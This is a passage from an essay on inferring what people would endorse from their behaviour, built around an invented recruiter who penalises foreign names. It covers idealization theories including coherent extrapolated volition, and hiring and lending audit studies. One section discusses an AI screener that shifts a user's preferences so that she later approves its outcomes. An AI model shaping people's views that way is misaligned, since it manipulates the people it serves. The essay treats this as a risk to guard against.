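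The first step removes the recruiter's late rejections, since each one saves her some work. The name penalty may pass this step, because she can apply it at ten in the morning, when she is unhurried, confident and has nothing to gain. It then has to be consistent with her other judgements. If she also thinks two applicants with equal records deserve equal treatment, she cannot keep both convictions, but consistency alone does not determine which one she should give up.

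Rawls treated a few convictions, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, as provisional fixed points that any acceptable theory has to fit. A fixed point like this rules out the penalty, but the firm has to find the conviction in the recruiter or supply it. The result also depends heavily on the range of principles she considers. If she considers only those close to what she already thinks, she may settle on hiring people who resemble those who have done well at the firm, which leaves room for the penalty. Rawls thought moral philosophy required a person to weigh every plausible set of principles and the arguments for each.

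### What an informed self would want

Richard Brandt suspected that making convictions coherent might only reshuffle prejudices. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he proposed exposing desires to facts instead. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the relevant available information at the moments when it matters. The process adds no value judgements, and the person's existing psychology determines how she responds to the facts.

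The recruiter would stop marking down the foreign degree once she took in that it was accredited. Brandt also expected the process to weaken desires generalized from untypical examples. If the recruiter's distrust of foreign names comes from one colleague who walked out after a month, picturing the forty who stayed may weaken it. But by this standard, a dislike counts as rational simply because it persists after she has taken in the facts.

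Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) changes the question to what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Philosophers call theories of this type ideal adviser theories because the informed self acts as an adviser. They improve the adviser's knowledge and reasoning but hold fixed the situation of the person being advised.

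The change most affects the recruiter's two-page rule. A fully informed recruiter would know how every applicant would perform, so she would not need a page limit. But she might want the actual recruiter, who has five minutes for each file, to keep it. She would probably also advise the actual recruiter to stop reading files at six o'clock.

Railton's theory is hard to apply to hiring because it concerns what is good for the person herself, and rejecting every applicant might be good for the recruiter. The firm has to ask instead what her informed self would want someone in her job to do. Railton had a separate account of moral rightness, in which the interests of everyone affected, including the applicants, count equally. That would weigh heavily against the name penalty, but the answer would no longer depend on what the recruiter endorses.

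David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that one informed self could compare all the lives open to a person. She may have to live a life to know what it is like. If she lives the lives in sequence, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, there is little reason to trust her reaction to remembering them all at once. Suppose the recruiter needs to know what it is like to be turned down two hundred times because of a name, and also what it is like never to have given one's name a thought. She cannot have the second experience while remembering the first. Connie Rosati added, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), that how people respond to information depends on their character. Someone able to absorb all of it might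 be so changed that her opinion would have no authority for the original person.

These objections are strongest when the question is which whole life would be best. They are weaker when a firm wants to know whether its recruiter would keep the name penalty after seeing how past hires turned out, because the recruiter would have much less to learn, and an ordinary person could learn it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

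The most ambitious standard comes from AI research. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a machine far more capable than people should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish to be, and had matured in one another's company. The machine would act on the results where they converge.

In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B. A harder case is close to the recruiter's. Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. A machine able to inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and made up that reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred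 he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

Suppose a recruiter marks down applicants with foreign names and says they would not suit the team. If she disliked them first and found the reason afterwards, and she believes that dislike is no ground for rejecting a good worker, extrapolating her values removes the penalty in the same way. But the result depends on what sort of person she wants to become and how she wants others to extrapolate her values. If she hoped to grow warier of outsiders, the same procedure could entrench the penalty.

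Yudkowsky gave three rough measures of how far to trust such a result. Distance is how hard the result would be to explain to the person as she is now. Spread is how unpredictable it is, and muddle is how far she contradicts herself. A recruiter is muddled if she would complain about a shortlist with no foreign names and also about one with several.

The weight of a wish depended on its strength and clarity as well as on how many people held it. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Among ten recruiters, one person's settled conviction that names are irrelevant could outweigh a vague unease shared by six. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. Within two days, Yudkowsky largely withdrew these rules from the starting design because he feared that a built-in duty to compromise would be almost impossible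 to remove, but he left them in the paper.

No firm could run this procedure. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reserves it for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated goals. Yudkowsky set a much tighter limit for people who help one another. They should stop extrapolating a friend's wishes once the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere for someone's "own good". A firm is more like a person helping a friend than like an extremely advanced AI. If a recruiter sees the evidence about her name penalty and still defends it, the firm can overrule her, but it cannot claim to be carrying out her wishes.

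### Endorsement by a later self

Informed advisers and extrapolated volitions belong to hypothetical people. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose consulting someone who will actually exist, namely the same person later on. They treat preferences as something that an AI system's actions can change, along with the rest of the world. Write *τ* for the whole course of a person's dealings with the system and *θ*<sub>T</sub> for her preferences at the end. The system may follow a policy only if

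$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

Here *D*<sub>refl</sub> is her dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by her final preferences, and *ε* is the amount of regret allowed. *D*<sub>refl</sub> is high if by then she would have preferred some readily available alternative. If the recruiter looks back after a year and regrets the good applicants she lost, the penalty fails the test. The test improves her judgment only by adding hindsight, and it takes as given any changes the year has made to her preferences.

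The learner may have influenced her views over the year. Suppose the screener has copied the penalty, so that a foreign-named applicant needs a better record than others to reach the top of the list. She may rarely see such applicants there, conclude that few are good, and end the year more confident in her distrust than when it began. She would then approve of the outcome, which would satisfy the requirement. Watson noticed a similar gap in Frankfurt's theory. The citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its members from birth, might have the second-order volitions that Frankfurt required. Watson conceded that the objection also applied to his own account.

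To guard against this, Kanwal and Tran cap the system's influence. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those she would have developed under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. They limit both the size of the gap at any moment and its sum over the whole period.

In an invented example of what the cap does, the recruiter's name penalty would stay at 0.8 without any screener. Over a year, one screener raises it by 0.02 a month, to 1.04. Another shows her how employees with foreign names have performed and lowers it by 0.05 a month, to 0.2.

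| Screener | Penalty after 12 months | Largest gap from baseline | Sum of monthly gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepens the prejudice | 1.04 | 0.24 | 1.56 |
| Reduces the prejudice | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.90 |

Limits of 0.3 on the gap and 2 on the sum would let the firm use the screener that deepens the prejudice but not the one that nearly eliminates it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where existing preferences encode discrimination, and that intervention may then be necessary. They also allow other baselines, such as a human tutor for educational systems. The firm could use a year of good training in fair selection as its baseline, but anyone who chooses that has already decided that a smaller penalty is an improvement.

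Another of their constraints forbids the system from increasing the factual errors behind a person's preferences. This would rule out the harmful screener if the screener worked by misleading the recruiter about applicants with foreign names. The constraint does not cover moral disagreement, so it would not help with a recruiter who has her facts right but still dislikes foreigners.

| Standard | What it improves | What it holds fixed | A habit that drops out | A habit that can survive |
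|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order volition | Nothing | Her beliefs and her wants about her wants | Late rejections she wishes she did not make | Marking down a degree through a false belief |
| Reflective equilibrium | Conditions of judgement, consistency | Calm, confident judgements, as a starting point | Late rejections that save her work | A name penalty she applies calmly |
| Informed desire | Information and its vividness | Her psychology | Marking down the accredited degree | A dislike that outlasts the facts |
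| Ideal adviser | The adviser's knowledge and reasoning | The recruiter's actual situation | Late rejections | The two-page rule |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Knowledge, thought, character, company | Her wishes about whom to become | A penalty that would horrify her better self | A penalty that people would still agree on |
| Later self | Hindsight | Whatever the period has made of her | Choices she comes to regret | Anything she has learned to approve of |

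### Why improve anyone's attitudes

Enoch's *Why idealize?* (2005) challenges theories on which a person's own attitudes make things valuable for her. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch, and the watch shows the time correctly only when it works properly. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and nobody would need to check the battery. By the same reasoning, if the recruiter's attitudes settle what is worth wanting, it is unclear why her rested and informed attitudes should count for more than her tired and ignorant ones. Replying that idealized attitudes give more acceptable verdicts does not help, because that is choosing a theory to fit the verdicts. The infallibility complaint therefore shows that such theories need idealization but does not give them a reason for it.

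One reply is that people already want things for the sake of something further. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A only because he is misinformed, so correcting him serves a want he already has. This reasoning justifies giving people information, but it is harder to use it to justify making them calmer or kinder. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of such theories have overlooked that idealization can play very different roles in them.

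Enoch's challenge is less of a problem for the firm than for the philosophers, because whether an applicant would do the job well does not depend on the recruiter's attitudes. Her opinion about it is like the reading of a watch, and rest and information should make it more accurate. The challenge therefore does not arise if the name penalty expresses a belief about performance. If the penalty expresses dislike, rest and information could make her judgement more accurate only if discrimination is wrong regardless of what she thinks of it. A firm that believes it is wrong regardless of her view has a reason to refuse the penalty without asking what she endorses.

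A firm that relies on what a recruiter would endorse still has to choose a procedure for determining it, and none is obviously right. Giving her full information is not enough, because she could know everything about every applicant and still be torn between her present colleagues' comfort and fairness to strangers. Facts about the applicants don't determine which matters more. The firm would also have to require her to be calm, sympathetic or consistent, and each requirement involves a judgement about which of her reactions deserve trust.

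Letting her choose the procedure doesn't help much either. If her present self chooses, her opinions about procedures are treated as infallible, just as her opinions about names would have been. If an improved self chooses, someone first has to decide how to improve her. Requiring her to approve of the procedure after going through it excludes very little, because if she were indoctrinated into becoming a convinced bigot, she would probably be grateful for it. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to revise its own procedure in light of people's wishes, but he left open whether different starting definitions would all lead to the same final one.

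### When the order of reflection changes the verdict

Even with the procedure settled, the order of its steps can matter. Suppose the recruiter reflects in two steps. In one, she reads a file showing that customers complain more often about staff with foreign-sounding names, although those staff make no more mistakes than others. In the other, she works out a principle from her firmest convictions about hiring and gives up whatever conflicts with it.

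If she starts with the principle, she reasons from one of her firmest convictions, that a shop may not turn away a saleswoman because its customers prefer men, and concludes that other people's dislikes are no reason to reject anyone. When she then reads the file, she takes the complaints as evidence of the customers' prejudice and drops the name penalty.

If she starts with the file, she sees the complaints as a problem caused by hiring, and she comes to hold, as one of her firmest convictions, that a recruiter should avoid such problems. The principle that now fits best is to hire whoever will keep the customers happiest. Her conviction about the saleswoman no longer fits, so she dismisses it as sentimental. She keeps the name penalty and now has a reason for it.

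Both versions of her have read the same file and done the same exercise. Each is consistent and can explain where the other went wrong. If either went back to reconsider her first step, she would do so with the convictions that step gave her.

The firm can avoid some of this problem by relying only on verdicts that do not depend on the order of the steps. Ten steps can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the firm cannot try them all, but it can have different recruiters take the steps in different orders and compare the results. The habit of marking down the foreign degree should disappear in every order, because anyone can look up whether the degree is accredited. If the name penalty disappears in some orders and remains in others, it is unclear whether she endorses it, and the firm has to decide on other grounds.

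The firm also has to write down its standard before it sees the verdicts, or it will be tempted to pick whichever standard gives the answer it wants. A workable standard would borrow from several of the philosophers. It would require the recruiter to be rested and to gain nothing from either answer. She would also need to know how her decisions vary with the candidate's name and the time of day, to have seen how past hires performed, and to have heard the best objection to each of her habits. The firm would then ask what she would want a recruiter with her workload to do, and would not attribute to her any view she rejects after hearing the case for it.

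## Finding prejudice, error and convenience in hiring and lending records

A recruiter cannot reflect on a habit that nobody has noticed. The invented case sets the name penalty at 0.8, but a real firm would have to measure it, and would also want to know whether it comes from dislike, a mistaken belief or something that makes the recruiter's job easier. Economists have studied both problems for decades, mostly among employers and lenders. They send out applications that differ only in the name, compare people with similar records, or check how applicants who were only just accepted later performed.

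### Changing only the name

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send out near-identical applications that differ only in signs of group membership, usually the name. Joe Collier did this with a single applicant when he had the St George's program score the same person twice. People are less consistent than a program, so researchers send many applications and compare averages:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A} y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B} y_i$$

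Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the score that application *i* receives, *A* and *B* are the sets of applications with each group's signs, and *n<sub>A</sub>* and *n<sub>B</sub>* are the sizes of those sets. With employers, the score is usually 1 for a callback and 0 for none, so the gap is the difference between two callback rates. For the invented recruiter's daytime applicants of quality 1, the gap is 0.73 − 0.55 = 0.18. The researchers assign the names at random, so strong résumés are as likely to get one kind of name as the other, and only the name or chance can explain a gap.

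Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 made-up résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago for *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They took distinctively Black and white names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped a few, such as Jerome, that many people did not recognise as Black. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a Black-sounding name on one of each pair.

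Résumés with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, against 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised the rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-sounding ones, an increase that could be due to chance. If employers had been using names to guess at skills not listed on the résumé, one might expect better credentials to narrow the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan thought existing theories of discrimination did not explain all their findings well, and they did not conclude that employers acted out of dislike.

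The method is also limited because it measures callbacks, not job offers, and some employers may not have noticed the names. The results apply only to people with distinctive names who look for work through newspapers, not to those who hear of a job from a friend.

### How unevenly the gap is spread

Four résumés are too few to judge an individual employer. In 83% of the Boston and Chicago advertisements, no applicant got a callback. Employers favoured the white-sounding names in 8.4% of advertisements and the Black-sounding names in 3.5%, but any one of these choices could have been a random error.

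In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters therefore tested the same employers repeatedly. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, aiming to send eight to each of 125 vacancies per company, with each company's vacancies in different counties. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white-sounding names and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names. This average penalty is roughly 0.12 on the scale where the invented recruiter deducts 0.8, compared with roughly 0.44 in the Boston and Chicago experiment.

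The gap varied widely between companies. The fifth with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against applicants with Black names, using a standard under which about one of the 23 is likely to be a mistake. Gaps varied little by region, while industry explained about half of the variation between companies. Companies that called applicants back from a few central phone numbers had much smaller gaps. This suggests that how a company organises hiring may matter, though these companies may also differ in other ways.

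The average gender gap was close to zero, but companies differed even more on gender than on race, because some favoured men and others women. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025), which combined 37 American studies covering 243,202 applications, also found no significant gender discrimination overall, but the results varied by type of occupation. A firm that finds no average gap across its recruiters therefore can't conclude that every recruiter treats men and women equally. If one department favours men and another favours women, a screener given each post's department can learn both biases.

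Finding the biased recruiters takes a lot of data. With 1,000 applications to a company, split equally between two groups, and a contact rate of 24%, the standard error of the gap in contact rates is about 2.7 percentage points, which is more than the average gap of 2.1 points. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) named 97 of the companies but gave them only three grades, so that one company would rank above another only when the evidence was fairly strong. White applicants got 24% more contacts than Black applicants at the companies with the worst grade and 3% more at those with the best. Only two companies received the worst grade. A firm would find it even harder to grade its recruiters, who may each handle only a few hundred suitable files.

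The size of a penalty can also change over time. Lippens (2025), in *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination*, reanalysed experiments covering more than 1.4 million applications and found signs that discrimination rises when unemployment is high. A firm that tests its recruiters when applicants are scarce may therefore underestimate the penalty in hiring records from years when applicants were plentiful.

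To run the experiment, the firm would add altered copies of old résumés to its recruiters' queues. It could later put the same files through a trained screener. Randomizing when each file arrives would also let the firm detect whether recruiters give lower scores late in the day.

The firm would then know the size of the name penalty but not its cause. Kline and colleagues describe what they measure as unequal treatment, "however motivated". The 0.18 gap would be the same if the recruiter disliked foreigners, wrongly believed that they were bad at the job, or had noticed a real difference between group averages. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, since the experiment only adds more observations of the recruiter's behavior. The motive matters less under American employment law, which prohibits treating applicants differently by race whether the reason is dislike or a belief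 about productivity.

### Comparing people with similar records

If the recruiters have left and the firm has only their old decisions, researchers can't run an experiment. Instead, they usually compare people from different groups whose files are otherwise alike. They do this with regression, a statistical method that estimates how large the gap between the groups would be among people with the same recorded features, called controls.

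In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) found that recorded risk factors explain most of the racial gap in American mortgage denials. They had confidential data on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, including recommendations from the automated systems that government-backed mortgage programs use to assess risk. These systems are not allowed to consider race or neighbourhood, and lenders are free to ignore their recommendations.

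| What the compared applicants have in common | Black–white gap in denials | Hispanic–white gap in denials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| The automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Also credit score, debts, income, size of loan, county, lender and other details | 2 points | 1 point |

A study from the early 1990s estimated the last of these gaps at about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the decline to lenders complying better with the law.

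The remaining 1 to 2 points could be discrimination or risks that lenders knew about and the researchers did not, such as a lack of savings. The researchers could check this against the automated systems' decisions, because those systems use some information that was missing from the data. Among applicants who looked the same in the data, the systems turned down Black applicants 1.5 points more often than white ones. The systems can't use race, so Black applicants must have been slightly riskier on average in ways the researchers could not observe. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the difference was close to zero.

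The researchers then looked at the 100 largest lenders. They called a lender strict if it denied many white applicants whose recorded features were good. The unexplained gaps were larger at strict lenders and close to zero at the least strict, as one would expect if strict lenders also set higher standards for savings and other unrecorded factors. Strict lenders' loans also performed better than their recorded features predicted. The 1 to 2 points therefore probably overstate how much lenders treated similar people differently, though these findings don't show that the true figure is zero.

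The recruiter's record has the same weakness. If she also read portfolios that the firm did not keep, differences in portfolio quality could look like a penalty for applicants' names.

Controls can also hide discrimination. Suppose a recruiter shortlists 70% of applicants who have done a well-known internship and 30% of those who have not, whatever their names. If 80% of applicants with familiar names have done the internship, but only 40% of those with foreign-sounding names, the recruiter shortlists 62% of the first group and 46% of the second. The 16-point gap disappears when her firm compares applicants with the same internship record. This is the right comparison for judging the recruiter, who ignores names. But if the company that offers the internship picks its interns by name, a screener trained on her decisions will reproduce the effects of that company's prejudice.

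Bhutta and colleagues recognise this problem. Someone who loses work to discrimination may fall behind on a debt, and the lower credit score that follows counts as an ordinary risk factor in their comparison. The score may also be less accurate for some people than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse at predicting default among minority and low-income mortgage applicants. Separate scoring models for each group hardly helped, because the main problem was that these applicants' credit files contained less information. People who have trouble borrowing also build less credit history, so a refusal now can weaken an application years later.

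The firm should therefore decide what it wants to know before it chooses its controls. To find out whether the recruiter reacts to names, it should control for everything she could legitimately have considered. To find out whether its record undervalues a group, it has to ask how each qualification in the file came about.

### The last person accepted

The economist Gary Becker proposed judging decisions by their results. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose expected profit is at least *t*. If it treats two groups alike, *t* is the same for both. If it is biased against one of them, members of that group have to clear a higher bar. An applicant who only just gets through has an expected profit equal to the bar for their group, so

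$$v^{*}_{T} - v^{*}_{R} = t_{T} - t_{R}$$

where *v\** is the expected profit from the marginal applicant, *T* is the group that may face the bias and *R* is the group used for comparison. If marginal members of group *T* turn out to be more profitable, the lender was holding them to a higher standard. The same reasoning would recover the recruiter's penalty exactly if she made no random slips. She would shortlist applicants with familiar names from quality 0 upwards and those with foreign-sounding names from 0.8 upwards, a difference of 0.8 at the margin.

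Comparisons between groups should focus on marginal applicants, those near the cutoff for acceptance, because averages can mislead when one group contains more outstanding applicants. Marginal applicants are hard to identify, especially since nobody knows how the rejected ones would have turned out. This gap in the data is called selective labels. Researchers can get around it when applicants are randomly assigned to decision makers who differ in strictness.

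In an invented example, a strict examiner and a lenient one each see 100 native-born and 100 immigrant applicants. The strict examiner approves 60 from each group, and the lenient one approves 70 from each.

| Group | Profit on the strict examiner's 60 loans | Profit on the lenient examiner's 70 loans | Profit per extra loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born | £24,000 | £25,000 | £100 |
| Immigrant | £18,000 | £20,000 | £200 |

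The ten extra loans to immigrants earned £200 each, twice as much as the extra loans to native-born applicants. These loans were close to the bar for approval, so immigrants faced a higher bar. Loans to immigrants earned less on average with either examiner, which might wrongly suggest that both were too generous to immigrants.

The calculation assumes that applicants are randomly assigned, so that both examiners see similar people. It also assumes that examiners affect profit only by approving or rejecting loans, and not, for instance, by advising borrowers afterwards. Finally, the lenient examiner must approve everyone the strict one would approve. If the two instead prefer different kinds of applicants, the extra ten are not the marginal applicants.

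### How a bonus produced bias

Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, applied this test to a British firm that made small, short-term loans at interest rates averaging about 600%. The firm's branches had assigned the 45,507 first-time applications in the data to 254 examiners by blind rotation. Immigrants went at random to examiners of their own background. Examiners could approve or reject a loan but not change its terms.

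The lender made a long-run profit of £197 on each marginal native-born borrower and £570 more on each marginal immigrant. It made £348 more on each marginal older borrower than on each marginal younger one, and its profits on marginal women and men did not differ significantly. Comparing averages would have understated the gap between immigrants and native-born borrowers, at only £102, and suggested a bias against women that did not appear at the margin.

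The examiners were evidently turning away immigrants and older people who would have made money for the firm. The likely reason was the examiners' bonus, which rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. Long-run profit depended much more on whether customers topped up their loans and took out others over the next year or two. Since 62% of examiners left within six months, the firm could hardly wait that long to reward them.

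Such a bonus can produce bias even if the examiner neither dislikes immigrants nor misjudges them. Suppose that every £100 of long-run profit corresponds to £50 on the short-run measure that determines her bonus if the borrower is native-born, but to only £25 if the borrower is an immigrant. If she approves everyone expected to reach £50 on that measure, she accepts native-born applicants from £100 of expected long-run profit and immigrants only from £200.

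If this explanation is right, the bias should disappear when the test uses early default instead of long-run profit. Dobbie and colleagues found no significant difference in early default between marginal immigrant and native-born borrowers, or between older and younger ones. This result is weak on its own because the margin of error was about 20 percentage points either way. Marginal older borrowers defaulted 14 points less often than younger ones, a substantial difference if real.

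The examiners' ranking of applicants is better evidence. The researchers compared the most lenient fifth of examiners with the next most lenient fifth, who rejected 8.5 percentage points more applicants. The stricter group had a default rate 2.3 points lower, but earned £29 less per applicant. Rejecting people at random would have been more profitable. The examiners were good at avoiding early defaults, which the firm paid them to do, but poor at finding profitable customers.

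The bias also appeared where the explanation predicts it. Among applicants with the same risk of early default, expected long-run profits were higher for immigrants than for native-born applicants, and higher for older applicants than for younger ones. There was no such difference between women and men, and no sign of bias against women. One possible reason is that immigrants and older people had less cash to fall back on, but the researchers lacked the data to test this. Dobbie and colleagues added in an earlier version of the paper that prejudice was an unlikely cause, because immigrants usually dealt with examiners of their own background and the examiners tended to be older themselves.

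The examiners' bias is therefore best classed as convenience. A system that imitated the examiners would copy it, and a system trained to predict early default would learn the same bias even if it never saw any of their decisions.

Dobbie and colleagues instead trained a rule to predict long-run profit. They started with the applicants the most lenient examiners had approved, because the outcomes of those loans were known, and worked out what would have happened if the rule had rejected some of them. For the same 8.5-point increase in rejections, the rule would have raised profit by £38 per applicant, whereas the examiners lowered it by £29. Without data on nationality, age and gender, the rule would still have raised profit by £33. Overall, the lender would have earned 21% more per applicant by following the rule, and 61% more on the marginal decisions. They concluded that such a rule could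 both raise profits and remove the bias.

Bias here means a departure from the lender's own aim. Someone who cared about whether borrowers were better off might doubt that a person refused a loan at 600% interest had lost anything, and would want to test the decisions against a different outcome. The choice of outcome is therefore a normative assumption. It is easier to justify for the firm with the résumé screener, since few people would dispute that the firm should hire for job performance.

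An outcome test can also miss discrimination. If a lender correctly believes that one group defaults more often and uses race to predict default, its marginal applicants may be equally profitable in every group, and the lender will then pass the test. A correspondence experiment would detect this discrimination. Bhutta and colleagues preferred a comparison with controls partly for this reason. They also preferred it partly because nobody had profit figures for individual mortgages, and default is a poor substitute for profit when the government bears most of the risk.

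### Matching results to faults

The firm could combine the tests. Suppose it pays recruiters a bonus for each new employee who completes a three-month probation, and people with foreign-sounding names take longer to settle in but do better after a year. Among employees who got an interview only because their file went to a lenient recruiter, the firm would compare those with foreign-sounding names to the rest, on both completion of probation and performance after a year. If those with foreign-sounding names do better only after a year, the bonus is a more likely cause of the penalty against them than dislike. If they do better on both measures, the recruiters probably dislike such applicants or underestimate them, and the firm can't tell which from these figures alone.

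| Test result | Likely fault | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical files fare differently when only the name changes | Prejudice or false belief | An accurate belief about group averages, or an incentive |
| No average gap, but recruiters have gaps in opposite directions | Individual prejudices that cancel out | Chance, if each recruiter handled few files |
| Identical files fare worse late in the day | Convenience | Fatigue that makes the recruiter misjudge the file |
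| A gap remains among people with similar records | Unequal treatment, cause unknown | Qualifications or risks missing from the record |
| A gap disappears among people with similar records | None by this decision maker | Earlier discrimination that affected the records |
| Marginal members of a group do better, both on the task's purpose and on the measure that sets staff pay | Prejudice or false belief | Lenient and strict staff who rank people differently |
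| They do better on the task's purpose only | Convenience, through a badly chosen incentive | Too little data to detect a difference on the pay measure |
| Changing the name matters, but marginal members of each group do equally well | Use of group membership as an accurate predictor | An outcome measure that is itself biased |

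## Collecting evidence of what demonstrators endorse

The firm can test its records to measure the name penalty and sometimes to find its cause, but these tests can't show whether the recruiter would endorse it. The firm's written standard requires her to be rested and informed and to have nothing to gain from the answer. The firm can look for choices she has already made in roughly those conditions, or it can ask her.

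### Working back from behaviour to a state of mind

Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem. A designer wants to know a state of mind, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement, but must infer it from behaviour alone. Their main example resembles the smoker who wishes to quit. A "smart" pantry orders food based on what its owner eats. He had limited himself to small bags of Doritos, but the pantry replaces them with bigger ones.

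They compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's sonar records how long each echo takes to return, and the crew can turn that into a distance only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Collecting more echoes would not make up for lacking that knowledge. Designers of value learners have no comparable theory. Psychologists can say that people rely more on stereotypes when they act automatically, but they can seldom say by how much.

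A partial solution is to compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Clicking on an article is more automatic than commenting on it, so content that attracts many clicks and few comments may be content people don't really want. A company can also survey a small sample of users, learn where their clicks don't match what they want, and apply the correction to everyone. Search engineers already learned from eye-tracking studies that people click on results near the top of the page even when lower ones are better, and adjusted their rankings to account for this.

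Extrapolating beyond the observed behaviour still requires an assumption. Suppose the recruiter's name penalty is 1.0 when she has one minute for each file and 0.8 when she has five. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 21 minutes, which would mean that haste causes the whole penalty. A curve that levels off at 0.7 also fits them, and would mean that most of the penalty remains however long she thinks. If she never spends more than five minutes on a file, we can't tell from her record which is right.

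### Choosing films in a hurry

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether haste adds to prejudice and whether an algorithm then learns the addition. Their model of a choice is

$$P(\text{choose}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u(1 - bg)}}$$

Here *u* is what the option is worth to the person, *g* is 1 if it comes from someone outside her group and 0 otherwise, and *b* is her bias. Haste raises *b* but does not change *u*. If *u* is 1, she chooses an option from her own group with probability 0.73. For an outsider's option, the probability is 0.69 when *b* is 0.2 and 0.62 when *b* is 0.5.

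In the first experiment, 981 Americans each chose four films from a series of recommendations, knowing they would receive a link to watch one of them. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly assigned each recommender a name that suggested a race and gender. They told some participants they had 15 minutes, which was plenty, and others they had only five. The rushed group also saw a clock counting down in milliseconds, which one participant called "kind of scary".

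Participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its recommender belonged to their own group when they had time to decide, and 3.1 points more likely when they were rushed. A regression in the paper gives 0.9 and 3.0 points. The unhurried preference was only weakly significant. The researchers then trained one algorithm on each set of choices, using details of the films, the recommenders and the participants, and had both rank films for the same held-out participants. The algorithm trained on unhurried choices ranked films about 1 place higher when the recommender belonged to the participant's own group, and the one trained on rushed choices ranked them 2.7 places higher.

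A second experiment used 753 white men, which made it simpler to define a participant's own group.

| Advantage of own-group recommendations | Unhurried | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, people's choices | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| First experiment, algorithm's ranking | about 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Second experiment, people's choices | 0.8 points (not significant) | 0.5 points (not significant) |
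| Second experiment, algorithm's ranking | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

This time the rankings showed significant bias, but the choices did not. One reason is that individual choices vary widely for reasons nobody recorded. The algorithm predicts the average choice for each combination of recorded features, which removes most of this variation and makes a small gap between groups easier to detect. Ranking also enlarges the gap. If an algorithm gives one film a 13.5% chance of being chosen and another 13%, it always ranks the first higher, much as a cutoff turned the recruiters' partial bias into total exclusion.

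The second experiment is weaker evidence about people than about algorithms. Participants' measured bias was no larger when they were rushed, although the margin of error was wide enough to allow for a bias of more than two points whether or not they were rushed. An algorithm can also learn a gap that arose by chance among the people in its training data, so a significant gap in its rankings doesn't prove that people in general are biased. A trial registration with the same title as the paper, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), describes a repeat with 1,600 white men, enough to detect a 2.1-point effect of haste on the own-group preference. The registration dates from just before the trial was due to start and gives no results.

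In a third experiment, different white men chose in a hurry, either from a randomly ordered list or from one ranked by an algorithm trained on the earlier rushed choices. Their preference for their own group was 0.8 points with the random list and 4.3 points with the ranked one. People tend to choose from the top of a list, so a firm could increase the bias by retraining its screener on recruiters' picks from the screener's own rankings.

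### The same pattern on Facebook

Agan and colleagues then compared Facebook's News Feed algorithm, which ranks friends' posts, with its People You May Know algorithm, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported deciding more carefully whom to befriend than which posts to react to, so the researchers expected more bias in News Feed.

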